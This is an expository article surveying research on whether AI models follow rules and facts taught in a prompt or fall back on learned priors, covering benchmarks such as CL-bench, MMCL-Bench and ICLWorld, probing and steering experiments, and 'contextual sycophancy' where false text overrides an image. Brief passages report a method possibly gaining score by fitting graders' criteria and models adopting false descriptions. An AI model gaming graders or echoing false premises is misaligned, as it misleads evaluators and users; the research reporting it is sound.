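| Invented names | Cat: "alpha" | The ability to recognise cats | "cat" |
| Reversed answers | Two cats, when asked if there are two: "no" | The ability to check for cats | "yes" |

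In the first row, the model already has everything it needs, and the demonstrations only have to get the model to use it. In the other two rows, the model must both recognise the picture correctly and apply a rule it has just learned. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, distinguish recognising a familiar task from learning a new link between pictures and answers. They argue that a proper test of learning a new link should be impossible to solve without the demonstrations' pictures. In one of their tasks, the model must work out from examples that it should multiply the two numbers a clock's hands point to.

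The mixture formula leads to the same distinction, because it can only redistribute probability among methods that already have some. Models have often counted legs, so a few demonstrations can make counting the most likely method. The method "recognise the animal, then call it alpha" starts with almost no probability, and the model has to assemble it from the prompt.

The answers also differ in whether they are true. Three is the correct count for a picture of a three-legged peacock, but a model that follows reversed labels must contradict the image, which it may have been trained not to do. An invented name avoids this problem, because labeling a cat "alpha" gives it a new name without making a false claim about it.

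Wang and colleagues object to reversed labels because a model can learn to swap "yes" and "no" from the text alone. This is a fair criticism of reversed labels as a test of vision, but it doesn't apply to Rostami's invented names, which a model can assign only by matching the new picture with those in the demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-7B's rise from 32% to 80% is therefore good evidence that even a fairly small model from 2024 could learn a new visual rule from examples. We can't infer much from Qwen2-VL-2B's failure about whether it could have learned to count legs.

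## New rules taught in the prompt

A prompt can teach dozens of new rules, such as the rulebook of a modified board game or the legal code of an invented country. This is harder than calling a cat "alpha" after a few demonstrations, which takes only one new rule. The model has to find the rules that apply to a case, combine them correctly, and keep using its ordinary knowledge for anything the rules don't cover.

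Rules taught in the prompt may contradict what the model knows, or they may only be new to it. A model has no learned prior for an invented card game, so the rulebook has nothing to contradict. In chess with one altered rule, the familiar rule gives a different answer in some positions, and only those positions are prior-conflicting. Without the rulebook, a model would fail at both games, because it would guess in the card game and apply the usual rule in chess. A score near zero without the rulebook therefore shows that a task depends on the rulebook, but not that the rulebook contradicts what the model knows.

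### Learning rules from long texts

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with text alone. Experts wrote 500 bodies of teaching material, such as product manuals, game rules and experimental data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented some of the knowledge, such as a fictional country's legal system, and altered some real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions. They also used sources too obscure or too recent for a model to have learned much from them. Only the altered material contradicts prior knowledge by design, and the main results, which are grouped by subject and type of task, don't report it separately.

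A response solves a task only if it meets every criterion, as in MMCL-Bench, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models in February 2026, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the teaching material, the solve rate fell below 1%.

Scores have risen only slightly since then. The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) gives results for several newer models from September. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), published in October, gives the best reported result as 28.1%, from GPT-5.1 with a method called PSCI. In PSCI, the model lists requirements, answers according to them, then checks and repairs its answer.

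| System | Reported | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | September 2026 | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | September 2026 | 27.0% |
| Hy4-preview | September 2026 | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with PSCI | October 2026 | 28.1% |

These figures exclude the strongest closed models of late 2026, so 28% is not the limit for current models. PSCI also includes examples written in the style of the grading criteria, so some of its gain may come from the model learning what the graders look for.

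Most of the failures probably have little to do with learned priors. Dou and colleagues sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in 55% of its failures, misapplied something in 62% and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. A model that ignores a rule may be relying on a familiar one, or it may just have left something out. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that was not in the software manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function. But its delivery plan left out the airspace request that the manual required, and it never filled in the drone's number or the destination, omissions that no prior belief about drones explains.

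The models usually had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 71.6% of the requirements it examined to an explicit statement in the task or its context. It also found that twelve methods of retrieving, reorganising or checking the material gave only limited gains over supplying all of it.

Training has helped more. The AllSpark Team took 3,515 public documents, such as technical standards and court opinions, and had a model rename the entities and change the numbers. The rewritten documents contradict the originals, which a model may have memorised. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero once the team had rewritten it. The team kept a question only if a stronger "teacher" model met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30%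 without it, and the two rates differed by at least 40 points.

Training on 9,625 of these examples raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 24.6%. Much of the gain may come from broader improvement rather than from learning to trust documents over memory, because the model's score on a test of instruction following also rose, from 57.7 to 69.3, and it improved on several tests of reasoning. Filtering out questions that the teacher could answer from memory made little difference. Training on 3,000 filtered examples produced a score of 19.2%, compared with 17.8% for 3,000 unfiltered ones, a difference of about 27 tasks.

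### Rules taught in pictures

MMCL-Bench, the May 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, presents its rules in diagrams, manuals, screenshots and videos as well as text. In each of its 102 tasks, the model must apply what it learns from the teaching material to a new case, usually a picture. In rule tasks, the material sets out a system such as a modified board game. In procedural tasks, the model must follow a manual or workflow, and in pattern tasks it must work out an unstated rule from examples.

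To make models depend on the teaching material, Chen and colleagues had AI agents change selected rules, definitions or specifications in existing content. They then gave each synthetic task, without its teaching material, to a fresh agent. They revised any task the agent solved, for up to three rounds, and dropped it if it was still solvable. This filter removes tasks that a model can solve from prior knowledge, but it keeps tasks with invented rules as readily as tasks with altered ones.

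The table gives the number of tasks that each model solved, worked out from the published percentages.

| Model | All (102) | Rules (49) | Procedures (32) | Patterns (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 thinking | 27 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus thinking | 21 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 thinking | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 thinking | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
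| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 thinking led with 26.5%, but the next two models were only one task apart. When GPT-5.4 thinking worked as an agent, which let it recheck the material, it solved 32 tasks (31.4%). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 19 as an agent, one fewer than it did otherwise. Stronger models have appeared since May, so these totals are somewhat dated.

### The shogi example

One rule task shows what it means to revert to a familiar rule. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players can "drop" captured pieces, or return them to the board. The standard rules forbid dropping a pawn in a column where the player already has an unpromoted pawn. The teaching material describes a similar game that allows two such pawns in a column but not three.

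| Player's unpromoted pawns in the column after the drop | Standard rule | Taught rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Legal | Legal |
| Two | Illegal | Legal |
| Three | Illegal | Illegal |

The altered rule and the standard rule give different results only when a drop leaves two pawns in the column. If every drop left one pawn or three, a test could teach the altered rule without creating a conflict. Drop B in the task is legal under the taught rule, but Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) classified it as illegal. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the standard ban on two pawns.

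The verdict alone can't establish this, because a model that learned the new rule but miscounted the pawns as three would also have called the drop illegal, and Claude might have overlooked the altered rule in the teaching material. The attribution therefore depends on Claude's explanation of its verdict.

### Reading the picture or applying the rule

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from the pictures, Chen and colleagues gave different versions of 24 tasks to GPT-5.4 thinking. They chose mostly synthetic tasks that could be put into words without changing their meaning, and left out long manuals.

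| What the model received | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The new case without the teaching material | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| The task as given | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| The task, with the new case also described in words | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| The task, with the teaching material and the new case also in words | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Words only, without pictures | 18 of 24 | 75% |

GPT-5.4 solved a net six more tasks when the new case was described in words and the teaching material stayed the same. This suggests that it had often misread the picture, for example by getting a coordinate or colour wrong, rather than reverted to a familiar rule. Putting the teaching material into words as well added only three more tasks.

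Each task is worth 4.2 percentage points, so a few tasks can change the score considerably. The rise from 62.5% to 75% is a net gain of three tasks. If three tasks changed from wrong to right and none changed back, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance would be 25%, compared with about 3% for six tasks. The rise is therefore weak evidence that teaching a rule in words works better than teaching it in pictures. The researchers also tidied the material when they put it into words, which may have made the rules easier to find.

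Six tasks remained unsolved even when everything was described in words. Chen and colleagues attribute some of these failures to long sequences of updates, where one mistake makes the rest wrong, and a few to overly strict grading.

The hardest group of tasks, assembly instructions, involves very little conflict with prior knowledge. The model sees a partly built object and has to find the matching step in an illustrated manual. On average, models solved 4.2% of these tasks. On a small set of them, GPT-5.4 thinking met 59.0% of the criteria unaided and 70.5% when told which page to consult, but it still solved none of them. A model has no familiar version of a particular manual's next step to rely on, so these failures lower the total score but aren't evidence about learned priors.

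### Why the total does not measure reverting

Chen and colleagues also had a model label the causes of each failed response. Three of the labels cover misreading a picture, failing to find the right page or region, and leaving something out of the final answer. The fourth, "context reasoning", applies when the tested model finds the right evidence but uses it wrongly. This includes reverting to a familiar rule, but also applying only part of a taught rule and failing to work out an unstated one.

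This label can therefore only give an upper limit on how often models revert. On rule tasks, it applied to 11% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 thinking, 27% for GPT-5.4 thinking and 39% for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning. It was more common on pattern tasks, where much of the difficulty is in working out the rule, and applied to 50% to 71% of failures across the six models.

Even the upper limit is uncertain, because a learned prior can affect what a model reports seeing, as when models report four legs on a five-legged puma. If a model's prior is that a column holds at most one pawn, it might report only one, and the labelling model could then classify the error as a misread picture.

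### New knowledge that contradicts nothing

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, July 2026) sorts 3,443 items into three levels to try to locate failures. The lowest level requires a model to find evidence in pictures, such as a route on a subway map. The middle level requires it to apply familiar methods to new information, such as calculating a company's return on equity from its annual report. The top level, "new knowledge learning", covers new rules, procedures and scientific conclusions.

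Little of the top level contradicts prior knowledge. In 581 of its 677 items (86%), a model must predict the findings of a recent medical paper from the parts before the results. The findings are new, but they need not conflict with prior medical knowledge, which should often help predict them. The other 96 items come from CL-bench, with tables shown as pictures. They make up 2.8% of the whole test, and only some CL-bench material alters existing knowledge.

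| Model | All levels | Top level | Medical papers (581) | CL-bench items (96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 0.285 | 0.354 | 0.412 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.199 | 0.219 | 0.255 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.196 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.186 | 0.196 | 0.229 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0 |

Qwen3.6-27B solved nine of the 96 CL-bench items, GPT-5.4 solved one, and the other models solved none, including InternVL, which has the best score on the top level. These are too few successes to rank the models. The different judge and all-or-nothing scoring also make it hard to compare these results with the text-only scores.

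The scoring of the medical papers may explain part of the ranking:

score = max(0, (correct findings − extra findings) / findings in the reference list)

Suppose the reference list has five findings. A model that gives four findings, three of them correct, scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. A model that gives eight, four of them correct, scores (4 − 4)/5 = 0, although it got one more right. The prompt asks for four to eight conclusions, so a model that tends to write longer lists is at a disadvantage.

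InternVL ranks first with an overall score of 0.2847, but the published scores imply that it would rank last without another dataset, MIRBench. MIRBench supplies 1,063 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, on which InternVL scored 0.48 and the other models scored 0.09 to 0.16. If the questions have the usual four or five options, the other models did worse than random guessing, which suggests that the scoring program could not parse many of their answers.

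Wei and colleagues list "prior override" among six types of failure, but they describe the types using representative cases and do not count how often each occurs. None of their three detailed examples involves a familiar rule. In one, the model reads a number from the wrong sign, and in another it takes the wrong value from a chart. In the third, it fails to work out how a procedure described in a paper should change a graph.

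### Teaching different rules for the same case

A test that changed the rule but kept the case fixed would separate reverting from other errors. In the shogi-like game, for example, the test could use the same drop each time, which leaves two pawns in a column, and teach a limit of one, two or three pawns per column. The table shows the correct verdicts and those that each of two errors would produce.

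| Taught limit | Right verdict | Model reverts to the standard rule | Model miscounts two pawns as three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pawn (standard) | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Two pawns | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Three pawns | Legal | Illegal | Legal |

The original example is ambiguous because both errors lead to the same wrong verdict when the limit is two. Raising the limit to three makes the verdicts differ. The version with the standard rule also shows whether the model can handle the position when nothing conflicts with its prior.

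*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design in November for agents that operate computers and simulated robots. Each of its 160 tasks has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules. In one task, the agent must rewrite the same notification in a different letter case in each version. An agent that always acts out of habit can succeed on at most one version of each task. Liu and colleagues taught the rules in text or through a video demonstration. In a control without any rule, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time.

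Current models did well on the computer tasks. When the rules were given in text, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.8% of them and GPT-6 Astra 75.5%, and video demonstrations worked about as well. On the 36 easy tasks, which apply a rule to several objects in one application, Claude completed 97% with text and 94% with video. The rules were often counterintuitive, so the best models of late 2026 seem to have little trouble following such rules in a short task. On the hard tasks, which span several applications, Claude's rate fell to 60% with text and 65% with video.

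GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three rules on only 38% of computer tasks. Ordinary unreliability could explain most of the drop. If the model succeeded on each version 76% of the time, independently, it would succeed on all three 44% of the time (0.76³). Because tasks differ in difficulty, the rate expected from unreliability alone should be higher than 44%, so habit may also have played some part, unless the other two versions were harder.

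Many of these rules are arbitrary conventions, such as a letter case or a stacking order, rather than altered versions of rules the model knows. At most, they conflict with a habit, as the request for a clock showing 2:35 does. To measure directly how often models revert to a familiar rule, a test would need to include that rule as one of the three versions and count how many failures under the other two follow the familiar rule.

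The robot tasks also show why it helps to check separately whether a model has learned a rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the corresponding tasks. Those failures probably come more from difficulty controlling the robot than from difficulty learning the rules.

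## What makes a learned prior hard to override

A model that accepts a false birth year for a celebrity will often reject a false occupation, even though it has learned the correct fact in both cases, possibly because some facts were repeated far more often than others in training. How the premise is presented and how much the model reasons before answering may also matter.

### How often training repeated the fact

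In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers about more and less popular subjects. They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough guide to how often the subject appears in training data. Each prompt contained one passage that supported the model's prior answer and one that contradicted it. Models kept the prior answer more often when the subject was popular. GPT-4's memorization ratio, which measures how often it kept its prior answer over the contradicting one, reached 80% for the most popular subjects.

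One passage restated the prior, so this result shows which of two texts a model follows but gives little evidence of how well it keeps to the prior when no passage supports it. When both passages contradicted the prior, GPT-4's ratio was only 8.9% across all subjects.

*Memory vs. Context?* reports a test of memory alone, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. In 17 of 31 text-only models, answers from memory were clearly more common for countries whose names appear more often in ordinary text. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such relationship. One suggested reason is that Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for the older Pythia models, may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals firmly. The word counts may also not reflect how often the names appear in Qwen3's training data.

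Gaps in knowledge could also produce part of the effect. A model that hasn't learned a country's capital has no answer to conflict with the false sentence, so it will probably follow that sentence. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals when nothing contradicted them, but the capitals they missed were presumably those of rarely mentioned countries.

For multimodal models, the closest evidence compares kinds of fact rather than how often facts appear. Models tested by Paraselli and colleagues resisted false occupations more than false birth years. Familiarity could explain this, since articles about a footballer mention football repeatedly and the year of birth perhaps once. But most of the subjects were famous, so the tests allow little comparison between common facts and rare ones.

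### How the premise is presented

Xie and colleagues also varied how they produced the contradicting text. When they only swapped names in a passage, for example placing the Washington Monument in "London, USA's capital", models often kept their prior answers. When ChatGPT wrote a new passage for each false answer, the models usually accepted that answer. The researchers attribute this to the new passages' greater coherence, but some were also more emphatic. One repeats several times that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of France, and cites a government website as proof.

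Details unrelated to credibility can matter as much. In the experiments on capitals, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised how often Pythia 2.8B answered from the context from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered that rate in some other model families, by up to 39 percentage points. Changing only the form of the question shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by up to 95 points. A single prompt format therefore gives a poor estimate of a prior's strength.

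Made-up passages may also exaggerate the problem. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gave models real documents containing the right answers to questions they had answered wrongly from memory. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on only 0.4% to 3.4% of questions, depending on the dataset. On average, it gave the right answer 77% of the time and a different wrong answer 21% of the time, so misreading the document was a far more common failure than repeating the remembered answer.

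These low rates are consistent with the studies in which models resist false text. A model's wrong answer to an obscure question is probably a weaker prior than its knowledge of the capital of the United States, and a genuine document is easier to believe than a doctored one.

In the few failures, the document often mentioned the model's prior answer. One document said that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its prior answer, Beyoncé. Llama2-7B's prior answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of such failures but in only 5% to 28% of all cases. To test whether the mention was a cause, Kortukov and colleagues added the prior answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On one dataset, Llama2-7B then kept its answer 12.5% of the time, up from 1.4%.

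They conclude that prior knowledge biases how a model reads. But a name in the prompt can influence a model's answer whether or not the model already believed it. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) describes how even a bare name or an irrelevant true statement can change a vision-language model's answer. Measuring the bias from memory would require comparing the effect of naming the model's prior answer with the effect of naming an equally plausible answer it had not given.

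### Detecting a conflict during a long answer

A model's final answer shows which source it followed but not when it encountered the conflict. Tang and colleagues looked for signs of the conflict while three open models reasoned at length. They built a separate set of questions for each pair of sources.

| Conflict | Material | Source treated as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Ordinary photographs with misleading descriptions | Image |
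| Image and prior | Generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand | Image |
| Prior and text | Questions about common misconceptions, each with a list of wrong answers | Prior |

GPT-5 divided the models' answers into about 155,000 short claims and checked each against the picture, the prompt and a reference answer. Three people reviewed a tenth of the labels and largely agreed. The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from a model's internal values at each token:

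p(label | h) = softmax(V h)

Here h is the list of internal values at one layer and V is the matrix the probe learns. The four labels are "no conflict" and the three types in the table.

When each claim was assigned the highest score within it, the probe ranked a claim with a given label above one without it 93% to 99% of the time. The signal was clearest in the middle-to-late layers, around 15 to 22 in the two 7-billion-parameter models. A more complex probe did little better, which suggests that the information is fairly easy to read from those layers.

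Detecting conflicts token by token, as the model writes, is harder. The probe detected about 53% of conflicting tokens and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. If 5% of tokens are conflicting, which is typical of these answers, about four in five of the tokens it flags would be false positives.

The probe may be telling the conflict types apart by recognising the prompt rather than the conflict, since all the prior-text questions follow one template and all the image-prior questions ask for the same four reasoning steps. This may be why it identified every prior-text answer correctly in two of the models. GPT-5 assigned the labels by checking facts, so the probe may also be partly detecting false claims, whatever caused them.

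### Pushing the answer towards one source

Tang and colleagues next tried to make the models follow a chosen source. One method adds a steering vector to the internal values. Another, visual contrastive decoding, adjusts the scores of possible next words to strengthen the influence of the picture. The third uses the probe to choose among the likeliest next words:

new p(word) ∝ p(word) × exp(α × q(word))

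Here q(word) is the probe's estimate that the answer will be free of conflict after that word, and α sets how much the estimate counts.

Pushing models towards the reliable source worked fairly well. The probe method cut obvious errors by about 30%. When the picture conflicted with the prior, contrastive decoding halved the share of claims that contradicted the picture. Pushing models the other way usually did nothing or made the answers worse.

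Tang and colleagues suggest that models have a built-in tendency to favour the more reliable source, and that this tendency is hard to reverse. The reliable source was the picture in two of the three sets, so this would not be a general preference for memory. The difficulty of reversing it may also come from the tools. The researchers note that the probe method mainly suppresses conflict and doesn't force the model to choose the weaker source. Pan and colleagues adjusted 30 attention heads and moved models towards the picture or the text about equally well, which suggests that better-aimed methods can work in both directions.

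The largest reported improvement was for one model on image-text questions, where the share of conflicting tokens fell from 10% to 2%. The same method lowered that model's rate only from 3% to 2% on image-prior questions, and the rate stayed at about 15% on prior-text questions. If the probe also counts the conflicts, a method that avoids words the probe flags as conflicting is almost certain to lower the count. The separate check of the answers' claims is better evidence that the method helps.

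### What reasoning can and cannot repair

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a contradiction, but also more text to attend to instead of the picture. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 multimodal models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 in science. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on counting objects, 4.6 on locating them and 3.3 on questions that require outside knowledge.

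The researchers split harder problems into sub-questions to find which step models struggled with. Some sub-questions required the picture, such as whether two triangles are similar, and others could be answered from text alone, such as solving an equation. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual ones. In logic puzzles, mistakes in reasoning about the picture caused over 80% of the errors.

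Jin and colleagues also divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and counted expressions of doubt about the reasoning and about the picture. Doubts about the reasoning were most common near the middle, while doubts about the picture became steadily rarer. Attention also shifted from the picture to the model's own text. Some of that shift is unavoidable, because written tokens accumulate while the number of visual tokens stays the same.

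When the researchers hid essential parts of the pictures behind mosaics, models expressed more doubt but often answered anyway. In one example, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the hidden area, found too little detail and declined to answer. A model that can use tools to re-examine the picture may therefore avoid some of the problem.

These tasks suggest that reasoning can help a model use an odd detail only if the model has already extracted it, although they don't set a premise against a prior. The results on altered images roughly agree. Open models with a reasoning mode did much better than others on scenes with reversed roles, which even weaker models could often describe correctly. Turning reasoning on helped only a little with unusual counts.

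### From usual conditions to altered ones

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed task conditions to study how well a high score reflects a model's general ability. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions. If x is 25 + 36 and w is base 10, the answer is 61. In base 9, where digits only go up to 8, the answer is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

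A model that has learned a general method of addition should do about equally well in base 10 and base 9, provided the two are equally hard. If it does much worse in base 9, part of its success in base 10 must come from something that works only in base 10, such as memorised sums. By the same argument, other skills that work only under default conditions are also partly memorised.

The argument fails if the model didn't understand the altered condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, an easier question whose answer also depends on the condition. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The table shows results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was told to think step by step in the main tasks.

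| Task | Altered condition | Check | Usual condition | Altered condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 90.0% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 90.9% | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging logical arguments | Premises that defy common sense | 97.4% | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 100% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
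| Placing objects on a map | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 100% | 98.0% | 9.0% |

In the chess task with the altered setup, GPT-4 did almost no better than guessing, which would give about 50%. It beat guessing on most other altered tasks, and models that did better under usual conditions generally did better under altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that general reasoning and memorisation coexist.

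These scores are dated, but later studies found similar drops. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems with counterfactual rules. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 leading models formal rules for running short programs. Accuracy reached 90% with standard rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with altered rules and more complex programs.

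Models sometimes reason well under altered conditions. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when a condition in a program changed and they only had to work out the new result. They scored below half when they first had to infer hidden facts from what had originally happened, so the extra inference caused more of the difficulty than the changed condition did. In the *ICLWorld* tests by Liu and colleagues, the best models of late 2026 also had little trouble following arbitrary new rules in short computer tasks.

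### Three rival explanations

A drop under altered conditions could have causes other than a learned prior. Each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A learned prior interferes | Errors cluster on the usual answer, and performance improves when no familiar answer competes |
| The model has had less practice | Accuracy falls as conditions become rarer, even when no familiar answer competes |
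| The model misread the instructions | It also fails simple questions about the altered condition |
| The model perceives the picture poorly | It can't report the altered detail when asked directly, and does better when words describe it |

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that models have had less practice with the unfamiliar task. GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. With 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. This suggests that it could already add in base 9 but had little practice doing so. However, the examples spelled out the steps, so they may have taught it part of the method.

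Wu and colleagues reply that a learner with a general concept of addition would not need to practice each base separately. But a person who understands bases will still be slower and less accurate in base 9, at least at first. The researchers expect people to catch up if they have enough time, and a model that gives a short written answer may not have the equivalent of that time. They also concede that altered versions of a task can be inherently harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and a musician may have to recall a tune in its usual key before transposing it.

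In a programming test from the same study, GPT-4 wrote programs for an invented version of Python that numbers lists from 1. Its success rate across 164 problems fell from 87.4% with ordinary Python to 68.2%. The drop was much larger on the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail, from 82.5% to 40.5%. Success on the remaining problems must therefore have fallen only from about 90% to 81%, so the unusual instructions did little harm by themselves. The test doesn't show whether the larger drop came from interference by the old habit or lack of practice with the new rule, because the 53 problems involve both.

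Thimmaiah and colleagues' design can separate interference from learned meanings from the effect of unfamiliar rules. In one version of their rules, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that "+" subtracts. In another, rare symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script take over the usual meanings. Both versions are unfamiliar, but only the first conflicts with the meanings the model has learned for the symbols, so a lower score on it would point to interference. However, the rare symbols make the programs 1.6 to 2.1 times as long in tokens, which complicates the comparison. The overall drop of 40 to 60 points can't separate the two effects, because it also reflects the complexity of the programs.

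In the earlier image comparison of animals' legs with drawn circles, the gains from demonstrations pointed to interference in Qwen3-VL 32B, but in Gemma-4 31B they fit interference and lack of practice equally well. CounterCount provides stronger evidence of interference, since most wrong answers on altered images were the usual number. Lack of practice alone would not concentrate the errors so heavily on one answer.

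GPT-4 passed the checks often enough that misread instructions are unlikely to explain its results. This argument is weaker for the other models of 2023. Claude 1.3 passed only 47.5% of the base-9 checks, so it may have scored about 1% on base-9 addition because it never understood the condition. Passing a check also doesn't show that a model will apply the condition throughout a problem, since it can name the next number in base 9 and still slip back into base 10 halfway through a sum.

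Poor perception can't explain failures in text-only tasks, but it may explain some failures when the altered condition is in a picture, which makes them harder to attribute to a learned prior. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* addresses this with a filter, since a model that correctly reports both the colour shown and the usual one has evidently seen the odd colour and understood both questions. Most tests of unusual leg counts have no comparable check, because reporting the altered detail is the task itself. In those tests, the drop in performance from ordinary to altered images may reflect both a strong prior and weak counting, and only separate tests of counting can show how much each contributes.

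## When the premise should be rejected

Most of the errors described so far occur when models answer from world knowledge instead of the premise. Models can also make the opposite error and rely on a premise they should have questioned. In one test item, a picture shows salt going into coffee, a sentence beside it describes sugar, and the question is about the sweetener. GPT-5.1 answered "sugar", which was wrong because the picture shows salt. The same answer would have been right if the prompt had asked what would be in the cup supposing the salt were sugar, because the sugar would then have been a supposition rather than a false report.

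### False descriptions beside a picture

The coffee item comes from *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026), which uses the term *contextual sycophancy* for cases where supplied text overrides what an image shows. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user's stated opinion. The paper's 998 cases pair 499 odd generated images and 499 ordinary photographs with a true, false or irrelevant sentence. The table gives accuracy on the odd images, where the right answer is always what the picture shows.

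| Model | No sentence | True sentence | False sentence | False sentence, picture described first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 44.1% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 35.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 29.3% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 38.3% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 56.2% | 60.1% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

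GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with a false sentence, but it scored only 26.3% with no sentence. The false sentences for these images support the prior answer, so a model that answers "sugar" may be relying on the sentence or may have given that answer without it. Surprisingly, the other five models scored higher with a false sentence than with a true one.

The wording of the prompts probably explains this. Some questions ask what is usual, but the expected answer is what the picture shows. For "What food is usually heated in a microwave?", the expected answer is "ice cream". Prompts that included a sentence also included an instruction to favour the picture if the sentence and picture conflicted. Only a false sentence creates such a conflict, so a model given a true one is free to answer "leftovers", which is a good answer to the question as written.

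The ordinary photographs give cleaner evidence, since only the false sentence conflicts with the right answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy on them fell from 64.0% with no sentence to 39.1% with a false one. The effect of false text depends on which model writes it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences, and when GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the odd images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%.

The last column shows results for a two-step remedy. The model first describes the picture without seeing the sentence and states its confidence. A second call then receives the question, the sentence and the description, with instructions to prefer the description when confidence is above 0.7 and to fall back on the text only when confidence is below 0.4 or the evidence isn't visible. Hiding the sentence during the first step mattered most for GPT-5.1, which scored 63.7% when the first step included it. For the other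 models, hiding it changed accuracy by between −5 and +8 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from splitting the task into two steps and from the instructions, which also make clear that the question is about the picture.

Lai and Huang describe their set as a stress test that can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Nobody independently checked the answers that Gemini assigned to the images. Lai and Huang designed the test to treat the picture as correct, but they acknowledge that a deployed system might do better to point out the conflict, ask about it or decline to answer when the picture is blurred or deceptive.

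### Misleading notes beside an X-ray

In medicine, a misleading sentence could lead to the wrong treatment. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) expanded 240 chest X-ray cases into 2,522 test items by adding different kinds of context to each image. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding, chose a plausible wrong one, and wrote or checked misleading material that supported the wrong one. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose from 12 possible findings. The table gives averages across models, counting only the cases each model had read correctly from the X-ray alone.

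| Added context | Answer became wrong, reliable version | Answer became wrong, misleading version | Of the latter, share giving the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
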